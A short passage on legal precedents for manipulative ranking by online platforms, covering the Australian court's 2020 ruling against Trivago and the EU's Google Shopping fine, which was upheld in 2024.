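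An Australian case against the hotel comparison site Trivago involved something closer to an arranged slate. In 2020, a federal court found that Trivago had misled people by prominently showing offers from booking sites that paid it more, even when cheaper offers were available. Trivago had also placed the price of a standard room beside that of a luxury room at the same hotel, which made the saving look larger than it was. The ruling depended on the false impressions these practices created, so it doesn't settle whether an accurately described decoy would be lawful.

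The nearest precedent for missing competitors comes from competition law. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its own shopping service a prominent place in search results while demoting rival services, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. That case depended on Google's dominance in search, and a regulator could not show similar dominance for most platforms that use slate optimizers.
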